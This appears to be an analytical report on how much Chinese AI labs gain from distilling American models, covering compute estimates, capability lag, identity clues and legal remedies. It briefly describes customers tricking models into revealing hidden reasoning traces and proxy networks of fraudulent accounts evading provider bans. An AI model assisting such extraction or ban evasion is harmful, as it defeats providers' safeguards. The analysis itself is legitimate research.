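Distillation can save a developer computing power directly, because the provider's chips generate the training text. It can also save computing power indirectly, because good examples can replace experiments and practice that the developer would otherwise run on its own chips. The direct saving is small compared with the computing power needed to train a large model. The indirect saving could be much larger, but estimates of it are rough.

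### The February campaigns in FLOP and dollars

The February campaigns collected 150 to 400 billion tokens if each exchange averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes. The table assumes that one developer obtained all this text and wanted to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 on it. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The table applies the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token and assumes an API price of $15 per million output tokens.

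| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with Claude | over 16 million | Anthropic |
| Tokens collected | 150 to 400 billion | Estimate in Interconnects |
| V3's active parameters | 37 billion | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| V3's pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Compute for V3's pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Arithmetic: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion |
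| Compute for one pass over the collected tokens | 3.3 × 10²² to 8.9 × 10²² FLOP | Arithmetic: 6 × 37 billion × 150 to 400 billion |
| That pass as a share of pretraining | 1% to 2.7% | Arithmetic |
| Price of the collected tokens | $2.3 million to $6 million | Arithmetic, at the assumed $15 |
| Price of 14.8 trillion tokens | about $220 million | Arithmetic, at the assumed $15 |

Training once on all the collected outputs would therefore add very little to the computing power used to train the model. DeepSeek needed 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At that rate, the pass would take 13 to 35 hours. A laboratory that can pretrain a model like V3 has more than enough advanced chips to fine-tune it on outputs it has collected, although Anthropic argues that distillation at scale itself requires such chips.

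This price estimate is probably high, because it treats every token as output, and providers generally charge less for prompt tokens. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that the Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. With a more expensive model, at $25 per million tokens, the same text would cost $3.8 million to $10 million.

The provider also uses a modest amount of computing power. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but if Claude used 100 billion parameters per token, writing 150 to 400 billion tokens would take 3 × 10²² to 8 × 10²² FLOP, about as much as one training pass over them. A laboratory that already had an equally good teacher could generate the tokens itself with a few per cent of V3's pretraining compute, but it would struggle to develop such a teacher in the first place.

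### Token counts for the other campaigns

Lambert's assumption gives very different totals for other campaigns. CNAS uses it to estimate that the Gemini campaign Google reported involved 1 to 2.5 billion tokens. Under the same assumption, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in September would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10% to 26% of the size of V3's pretraining corpus. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost $23 million to $57 million.

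Trillions of tokens is far more text than fine-tuning normally uses. Lambert says the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens and that a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. If Alibaba did collect trillions, it presumably discarded most of them, used them in pretraining, or had Claude do other work such as cleaning data.

The assumed token count per exchange may also be too high. The US agencies mention only "billions of tokens" across millions of requests. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the February campaigns would have produced only 16 billion tokens and Alibaba's 151 billion. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its token counts, which it needs for billing.

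### Why bought text does not replace pretraining

A developer could in principle pretrain a model entirely on outputs bought from a stronger one. For DeepSeek's V3, that would take 37 to 99 times as many tokens as Lambert estimated for the February campaigns. It would cost about $220 million, some 40 times the $5.3 million at which DeepSeek valued the chip time for pretraining.

Training on Claude's outputs would not directly save training compute, because each token takes the student the same 6 FLOP per parameter whether it comes from Claude or from a web page. The developer saves compute only if the student learns more per token from Claude's text, so that fewer tokens or a smaller model will do. This is plausible for worked proofs and debugging sessions, where good examples are scarce, but much less plausible for the general knowledge of language and the world that a model learns from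 trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

Distillation is therefore most useful after pretraining, when a few billion well-chosen tokens can change what a model does. But the developer must first pretrain a strong base model, which accounts for at least 97% of the compute in the example.

### Practice, grading and serving users

In reinforcement learning, a teacher's examples can save more computing than it takes to write them. With DeepSeek's groups of 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets all 16 wrong in about 85% of groups, so most of its practice is wasted. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to 30%, it gets all 16 wrong in only 0.3% of groups. The developer then needs about 3 attempts for each correct answer instead of 100.

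Reinforcement learning took little compute when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. If the model's 5.3 million responses averaged 10,000 tokens each, generating them and training on them took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of V3's pretraining compute. Skipping this stage would have saved little. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning, on longer tasks, so wasted attempts use more compute.

Using a teacher as a grader moves more of the computing to the provider. A model has to read an attempt to grade it, and reading a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, the same as writing one. A grader as large as the student therefore does about as much computing as the student did to write the attempt, even if it outputs only one word. Buying outputs can also spare a developer from hiring experts to write solutions, though that saves money and time rather than FLOP.

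Lambert stresses that the student model still has to make its own attempts in reinforcement learning. Distillation gives the student a better start, which makes those attempts more productive, but the developer may well set harder problems instead of using fewer chips.

Distillation also doesn't remove the need for computing power to serve users. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters that wrote a trillion tokens a day would use 7.4 × 10²² FLOP daily, matching the compute used in its pretraining after about 44 days. A developer can reduce this compute by distilling a skill into a smaller model, and many Chinese companies want distillation for this purpose. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, says that the technique can preserve selected skills in models that are cheaper to run but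 does not eliminate the need for advanced computing power. If Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, they saved serving compute by reselling another company's model rather than through distillation.

### The research behind a final training run

The FLOP figures so far cover only the training of one finished model. Laboratories use most of their research computing for other things, including small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the split for three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, with 22.6% going to final runs, and Zhipu spent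 $216 million in the year to June 2025, with 12.3% going to final runs.

Distillation could save the most on research experiments. A follower that knows a skill is achievable, and has thousands of examples of it, can skip many of the experiments the leader needed. Even if MiniMax had needed no research computing beyond its final runs, its bill would have fallen by a factor of 4.4, and Zhipu's by a factor of about 8. To cut its bill to a third, MiniMax would have had to avoid 86% of its spending on that other research computing. The leader's outputs can't easily replace that much, since a developer still has to test its own architecture, software and mixture of training data.

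Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final training runs because they can learn from leaders, through distillation or other means. MiniMax's spending fits this expectation but Zhipu's does not, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that the split in FLOP may differ from the split in spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

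The budgets may also predate these companies' large-scale distillation. The US agencies place MiniMax's distillation for its M2 model in late 2025, when the spending period was ending or already over. Later accounts from MiniMax and Zhipu would be more informative, particularly if experiments took up a smaller share of spending.

Even a small saving in computing would have made distillation worthwhile for MiniMax. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange and a price of $15 per million tokens, its 13 million exchanges would have cost about $2 million to $5 million, less than 5% of the $109 million it spent on research computing outside its final training runs.

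### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known claim about cheap training is DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million, which is for V3, not R1. It covers 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 of later training, priced at an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek says in the same report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

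The figure is credible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's published size that training should take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. These estimates rely on DeepSeek's description of the model, so they can confirm that the numbers are consistent but not that DeepSeek disclosed everything.

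The published figure's most important omission is probably the cost of research. If DeepSeek divided its spending as the three companies in Denain and Wu's analysis did, a final run of $5.6 million would imply total research computing of $25 million to $58 million. The comparison is crude because those companies' shares cover several models, but it suggests that the published figure is a small part of the cost of developing V3.

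The agencies instead call the figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek acquired through distillation, but they don't estimate that cost. DeepSeek's table allows a rough estimate. At the speed of pretraining, 5,000 chip-hours would be enough to train on about 28 billion tokens. At $15 per million, those tokens would cost about $420,000, or 7.5% of the published total. The cost could have been higher if DeepSeek bought many more tokens and discarded most of them, or used some in pretraining, where each 1% of the corpus would have cost another $2.2 million.

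On these assumptions, adding the price of the data could raise the total by a few per cent or possibly double it, but the total would still be far below OpenAI's $5 billion research budget. The agencies may instead mean what American companies spent to build the models that produced the data. That sum is much larger, but a buyer does not normally count its supplier's development costs as its own. It belongs in a separate estimate of what it would cost to reach V3's abilities if those models did not exist.

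DeepSeek also used outputs from a model in its own R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the cost table doesn't list the training of that teacher model separately. Even distillation within one company can make the final model seem cheaper to develop than it was.

### Measured savings from on-policy distillation

The clearest measurements come from on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes text and the teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 400,000 worked examples brought it to 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps, using 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP across teacher and student.

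Thinking Machines estimated that the student would need about 2 million examples to reach 70% by fine-tuning alone. Training on them would take 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, nine times as much as the on-policy method. Generating the examples would take the teacher another 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which raises the ratio to about 30. The researchers extrapolated from a smaller training run instead of carrying out this one, so both ratios depend on the trend continuing.

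Thinking Machines cites a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team that requires no extrapolation. Starting from a similar model, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on the same test after 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

These savings are large, but a customer of Claude or GPT usually cannot get them, because the method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. An API that gives probabilities only for the model's own responses is not enough. Thinking Machines' ratios do not apply to methods that use only the teacher's text, which give the student a less direct signal.

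Chinese laboratories can get the full benefit of distillation from models they own. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a review of published training methods, describes how DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for different subjects with reinforcement learning and then distilled them all into one model. Xiaomi and Zhipu use related methods. The teachers are mostly the same size as the student and start from the same base model, so the laboratory has already spent the computing power for their reinforcement learning. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to combine their skills, without using an American API.

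The method may also work less well on the long tasks that the accused laboratories are said to want. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), which summarizes a later paper, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, reports that scoring one token at a time is surprisingly brittle over long sequences and that the later paper proposes a fix. An efficiency ratio measured on competition mathematics may therefore not predict how much computing power it takes to train a coding agent.

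### Estimates of the total saving

Epoch AI guessed that distillation gives a severalfold saving by comparing the pretraining compute of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with that of ordinary models with similar scores. The distilled models matched the ordinary ones with several times less compute on GPQA Diamond and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. This wide difference suggests that the saving depends mainly on which skill a developer wants.

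For broader ability, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the models were the same size, Olmo 3 needed only a sixth of the training compute. Epoch AI treats this saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because Olmo's developers also improved other parts of the process.

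The sixfold figure also leaves out the millions of chip-hours used to generate Olmo's data. For comparison, V3's entire training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, on different chips. Olmo's developers had to supply the computing for data generation themselves, but when a laboratory buys outputs through an API, the provider supplies it.

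## How much of Chinese laboratories' progress distillation explains

A laboratory can save computing power through distillation even if most of its progress comes from other sources. Outsiders have tried to infer distillation's share from Chinese models' lag behind American ones, their weak test results, how their outputs identify them, and their release dates. This evidence can show that particular claims are wrong or doubtful, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage.

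### How to read the lag

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, whose data run to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistical model behind it, which comes from educational testing:

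expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope a determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 should score 50%, one at 150 (GPT-5's level) should score 73% and one at 155 should score 88%. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results it has, so a model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark.

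Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking that day's best Chinese score and finding the last day when the leading American model was no more than one point ahead of it. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April that year, scored 146.8, so the lag was more than eight months.

Small revisions to the scores can change the estimated lag a great deal. In a later edition of the index, Epoch AI raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 144.6 to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3. Under the one-point rule, V3.2 would then have matched every American model released before GPT-5 in August, and the lag at the end of 2025 would have been about five months.

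That later edition also contains Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the two estimates don't show that the gap shrank from seven months to four, because the second calculation is more lenient. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled test results. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the average would have been six months. Its previous estimate for open-weight models, up to October 2025, was three months.

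The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. scaling01 puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the leading American models on ECI, but only about 1.5 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems. On narrow hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

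### What could cause a steady or shrinking lag

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models' steady lag of a few months since early 2025 is a sign of distillation, because Chinese laboratories need that long to distil each American release and bring out a model of their own. But the lag would also stay constant if the two countries had started from different points and improved at the same rate. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, cites a seven-month lag and attributes it partly to America's advantage in computing power.

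The institute adds that the American lead might be far larger without distillation. That may be true, but the size of that lead is unknown, and distillation's share of Chinese progress depends on it. The observed lag of seven months is consistent with distillation having cut a nine-month lag by two months or a 14-month lag by seven.

SCSP concedes in its October report that "convergence does not establish causation", and that benchmarks cannot separate Chinese laboratories' own progress from gains through distillation. The report's timeline also fits poorly with the idea that the alleged campaigns drove the convergence. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, before most of the campaigns that US companies and agencies have described. It then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, when, according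 to the agencies, Alibaba and MiniMax were distilling American models. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without the later campaigns.

scaling01 looked for a point at which Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. This roughly matches the agencies' dates, but scaling01 does not think it a good way to date the start of large-scale distillation. Followers already know which direction works, laboratories can practise for the skills that the index tests, and the analysis picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories.

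In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see a repeating cycle rather than a single trend. An American laboratory introduces a new kind of model, and others work out how it was made and catch up. Open models took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the start of the agentic era. They mention both reverse engineering and distillation as ways for followers to learn the leader's methods, so improvement in either could shorten the cycle.

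### Results on private and unfamiliar tests

A laboratory that has acquired only selected skills should do worse on unfamiliar tests than on familiar ones. *How far behind are open models?* looks for this difference across 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. For example, o1-preview reached several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

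By this measure, open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap was similar for Chinese models alone. Kimi K3 fits this pattern. According to scaling01, Moonshot published strong results on 35 benchmarks, few of them in mathematics, but K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of mostly private problems.

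Some of the difference may come from how researchers run private tests. They often use outside companies to host open models so that the questions stay secret, and a faulty set-up can lower those models' scores. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Both factors would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

Another check compares scores on successive years of the same exam. In results from Artificial Analysis, seven Chinese models lost an average of 21% of their AIME 2024 score when they took the 2025 version, while 12 Western models lost 10%. Losses varied widely among the Chinese models, with MiniMax-M1 losing 28% and Alibaba's Qwen3 only 2%. In results from Vals, another testing company, Chinese models lost an average of 11.2% and Western models 10.8%. The disagreement suggests that the gap between Chinese and Western models depends heavily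 on which models a tester includes. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Even a clear difference would not show that distillation caused it. Training on Claude's solutions to programming problems produces a model that is good at such problems and weaker elsewhere, but so does training without American outputs on practice tasks that resemble public benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues say that such tasks are easy to build, and Epoch AI considers this kind of training a plausible reason for open models' weaker results on private tests. A company may also concentrate on coding because its customers pay for it.

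### Names and writing style

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, researchers asked the model ten times who it was, with no other instructions. It answered "Claude" four times, according to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*. Three days later it no longer gave that answer, which suggests that Moonshot had changed how it ran the model.

Lambert thinks Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers fine-tuned them on Claude's outputs, including extracted reasoning. A model that learns to predict Claude's text also picks up the phrases that tend to accompany it. But a model can learn another model's name in other ways. *Who do LLMs self identify as* says that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, almost any model trained as an assistant would say OpenAI had made it, because ChatGPT was the main example of an AI assistant in the training text.

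*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows that a little training can change the name a model gives itself. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-3-32B, an open base model, on 1,000 everyday questions and answers, with every mention of a model or laboratory removed. The model called itself Claude in 2.8% of its responses to questions about its identity after training on human-written answers, and in 52.8% after training on answers by Claude Sonnet 4. It had probably already learned from web text to associate this way of writing with the name Claude. Before any fine-tuning, it claimed to be GPT in 25.6% of responses.

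Style seems to have been the main cause. When the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English, the effect almost vanished in two of the three models and partly survived in the third, DeepSeek-V3.1. The experiment was small, with a single run of each set-up and 22 identity questions. Still, it shows that 1,000 ordinary answers can make a model give the wrong name, so a wrong name is a poor measure of how much one model has learned from another. The researchers also note that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes says it is DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. Treating a wrong name as proof of distillation would therefore mean concluding that Anthropic had distilled DeepSeek.

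Comparisons of writing style give mixed results for Moonshot. EQ-Bench, which compares models by the words and phrases they overuse, placed a 2025 Kimi model closer to Claude than to Kimi's own base model. K3 was less like Claude in a test by the researchers who had asked it its name. In scenarios that rewarded lying, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced its honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of responses, compared with 11% for K3. K3 used em-dashes in 95% of responses, close to GPT-5.2's 92%, while Sonnet used none. The researchers picked these markers by hand and call the analysis exploratory.

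The same researchers describe a stranger clue found by Ryan Greenblatt. When he supplied the beginning of K3's answer, the model sometimes completed it with a Claude model identifier that includes a date, though Claude never gives such an identifier as its name. These identifiers appear both in the records that Anthropic's API returns and in public code, so K3 may equally have learned them from collected exchanges with Claude or from the code.

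### Which American models could have trained R1 and V3

Release dates are firmer evidence because developers cannot train a model on the outputs of one that does not yet exist. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 American models came out after both.

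DeepSeek later updated both models, and the agencies may have meant the updates as well. The table uses release dates from Epoch AI's data and gives the first V3 or R1 release after each American model.

| American model | Released | Next V3 or R1 release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 | 227 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 | 28 |
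| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 25 March 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 17 April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 63 |

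The updates resolve part of the problem. Claude 3.7 could have helped train the March version of V3 or the May version of R1. GPT-5 came out after both versions of R1, so it could have contributed only to V3.1 or V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to V3.2, but it came out at the end of September, well after the period the agencies give. Either the period or the list must be wrong. The agencies also describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which suggests they meant the original version.

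The original R1 brought Chinese models closest to American ones. Of the models in the agencies' list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model were available in time to train it. The list does not include o1, the American reasoning model on sale in late 2024 and the most obvious teacher for R1. DeepSeek may have used models that the agencies left out, but the list gives little support to the idea that R1 learned to reason from an American model.

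### Whether Fable 5 could have trained Kimi K3

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. But Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The Japanese news site ASCII.jp also gives 1 July, in *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026).

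The agencies did not claim that K3 was pretrained on Fable's outputs, which is the claim Xian's joke rebuts. Nobody could pretrain a model of K3's size on those outputs in 37 days, let alone 15, but fine-tuning takes much less time. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips could train V3 on 20 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, in about two hours. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3, so the same job might take less than a day.

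The data work and reinforcement learning that follow take longer. Given the timing, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. Nobody has confirmed this claim, but if it is true, most of K3's training was over before Anthropic released Fable 5.

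Moonshot could still have added Fable's outputs in a late round of fine-tuning or used Fable to grade some of K3's attempts. Late training can improve a particular skill, so the agencies could be right that Moonshot used Fable, and Lambert could also be right that it made little difference to K3 overall.

Despite the short interval, Moonshot could still have used other Claude models. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes several that came out in 2025, and Anthropic says that Moonshot sent most of its traffic between May and July 2026 to Opus. These models had been available long enough to influence K3's main training. But the reasoning extraction that OpenAI linked to people at Moonshot peaked on 24 and 25 July, after K3 was announced, so those outputs would mostly have helped train a later model.

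### Other explanations for Chinese progress

K3's size may explain some of its ability. The model has nearly twice as many parameters as DeepSeek's V4, according to scaling01. Shen reports that some of the experts who rejected the American accusations pointed to technical innovations in K3. SCSP also accepts that Chinese engineers have made real gains. Chinese laboratories can also learn from published research and from each other's open models.

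CNAS also mentions smuggled chips and hardware used remotely abroad, which are another possible explanation for the laboratories' progress. NDTV reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and also said that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. If he is right, some of the progress that Washington attributes to distillation may have come from additional computing power.

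The lag can also shrink if American companies hold back their best models. scaling01 thinks K3 most likely seemed to catch up because OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying releases over security and legal concerns. If so, the gap between the laboratories' internal models could have been larger than the gap between their released ones.

These causes also interact, so a single percentage for distillation's share of the progress would be misleading. Suppose distillation alone would raise a model's score by two points and extra chips alone would also raise it by two, but the two together would raise it by six because the extra chips let the developer make better use of the outputs. Removing either one would then lower the score by four points. The two losses add up to eight points, which is more than the total gain of six.

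### The experiment that nobody has published

Moonshot could measure distillation's contribution directly by training K3 again without the American outputs and keeping everything else the same. The difference between the two versions would probably be largest if Moonshot replaced those outputs with nothing. If it used solutions from human experts or from the best open-weight model instead, the difference would be smaller, but it would better show how much capability Moonshot would lose without access to the American models.

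Outsiders cannot repeat Moonshot's training because they don't have its data, its practice tasks or the record of what it collected. Published weights are not enough. Anyone can fine-tune DeepSeek's V3 base model, for example, but they can't remove whatever the model learned from chatbot text during pretraining.

Anthropic could run a smaller comparison between Claude and an open-weight teacher, using the prompts it has already attributed to Moonshot. This would show how much more a student could learn from Claude's responses than from the open-weight teacher's, but not whether Moonshot used Claude's responses or how much of the advantage would remain after Moonshot's own reinforcement learning.

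### Past restrictions as a natural test

If a laboratory suddenly lost access to American models, outsiders could compare its progress before and after. They would also need to compare it with laboratories that kept access, since all of them might slow down for some other reason. Past restrictions have not caused such a loss. American companies tightened their controls after the dispute over R1, but Chinese users kept access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad, according to a House committee's findings reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic says operators replace the accounts it bans, and that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

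A Chinese laboratory's steady progress after such a restriction therefore does not show that it could do without American outputs. The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which one person partly blamed on better safeguards, is a more promising case, but it coincided with the new US limits on renting chips abroad. Researchers would need the American companies' traffic records to separate the two causes, because those records could show whether Zhipu lost access before its work slowed and whether its rivals kept access.

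## Whether terms of service, law and sanctions restrain distillation

American AI companies forbid customers to use model outputs to train competing models, and the US government has threatened to punish Chinese laboratories that do so. As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 no provider had sued a laboratory for distillation, and the US government had not sanctioned one for it.

### What the providers' terms forbid

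Customers accept a provider's terms before using its API. OpenAI's 2025 business terms forbade customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, except when fine-tuning models on OpenAI's own service or developing in-house models that only sort or classify data. Anthropic's commercial terms were broader. They barred customers from using Claude to build any competing product or service, including a competing model, and from reselling access without approval. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred customers from developing competing models and from trying to extract or replicate the model behind the service.

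OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in an output to the customer, and Google says it will not claim ownership. The customer therefore owns the outputs but has agreed not to use them to train competing models.

Terms of service bind only the customer who agreed to them. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court held the buyer of a telephone directory on disc to the licence in the box. It added that the licence would not affect someone who found the disc in the street.

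A laboratory can get a model's outputs second-hand without agreeing to the provider's terms. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. The people who had those conversations had accepted Anthropic's terms, but buying a transcript does not make SenseTime a party to their agreement. Anthropic could argue that SenseTime knowingly induced others to break their contracts, but that is a separate claim and harder to prove. A laboratory that uses public collections of conversations, like those Gudibande and colleagues used, is even further removed from the original agreement.

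### Breach of contract

A provider's simplest claim is against a laboratory that opened accounts itself, because the terms bind the laboratory even if it used a false name. Even this claim has weaknesses. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that model developers had suspended accounts for breaches but had never sued for damages or an injunction. They think the developers had good reason not to sue.

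Henderson and Lemley's main doubt is about preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. If copyright law lets anyone use a text, a company may not be able to regain control of it through a standard contract. Courts disagree about how far preemption extends. The *ProCD* court enforced a contract over telephone listings that copyright did not protect. In 2024, however, a federal judge in California held that copyright law barred the social network X from using its terms to stop a company from copying users' posts, which X did not own. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce bans on building competing models than bans on harmful uses.

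Damages would also be hard to calculate. The laboratory has often paid for its tokens, so the provider's loss is the business it loses to a better rival. To calculate that loss, the provider would have to show how much its outputs improved the rival's model, which nobody outside the laboratories has managed to measure.

### Copyright in machine-written text

Copyright binds everyone, including people who obtain outputs second-hand and never agreed to the provider's terms, but American law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the US Copyright Office said the same year that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make someone the author of the output. Even if an output contained something protectable, the provider's terms would usually have transferred the rights to the customer.

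In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence in a copyright case. Ross had used the legal publisher Thomson Reuters' case summaries to train a competing search tool. The judge rejected Ross's defence that this was fair use, partly because the two companies were competitors, and Ross appealed. Thomson Reuters' editors had written the summaries, and if a language model had written them instead, the company might have had no copyright to enforce.

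### Trade secrets and improper means

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Someone who takes the information by "improper means" is liable. Under the federal statute, these include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. Reverse engineering, or working out how a product works by studying it, is not improper.

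A seller normally loses trade secret protection for whatever buyers can lawfully work out from the product. *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too*, by the law professor Camilla Hrdy, examines this problem for companies that sell their secret as a service. AI companies therefore keep their models on their own servers and forbid reverse engineering in their terms of service. It is an open question whether breaking such a term makes an otherwise lawful method improper.

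A trade secret claim would have to be that millions of Claude's answers together reveal something that no single answer does, since Anthropic sends each answer to a customer who may publish it. IAPS thinks the collected answers might qualify as a trade secret, but calls this "a novel interpretation". *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals case, gives it some support. A competitor's software had collected millions of insurance quotes from a free public website, and the court held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone was free to look up a single quote.

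Trade secret claims are stronger for hidden reasoning traces than for ordinary answers. Providers withhold these traces, so a customer who tricks a model into reproducing them gets something the provider never meant to sell. The activity that OpenAI linked to people at Moonshot fits this description better than ordinary collection of answers does. OpenAI would still have to prove who was responsible and what they obtained. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, adds that connecting particular outputs with a competitor's abilities is difficult under trade secret law.

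### Fraud and unauthorised access

Laboratories that distill other companies' models are most exposed legally when they use false accounts, because a claim based on false accounts does not depend on who owns the model's output. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Selling the credentials may be a separate crime, and handling the payments may be money laundering.

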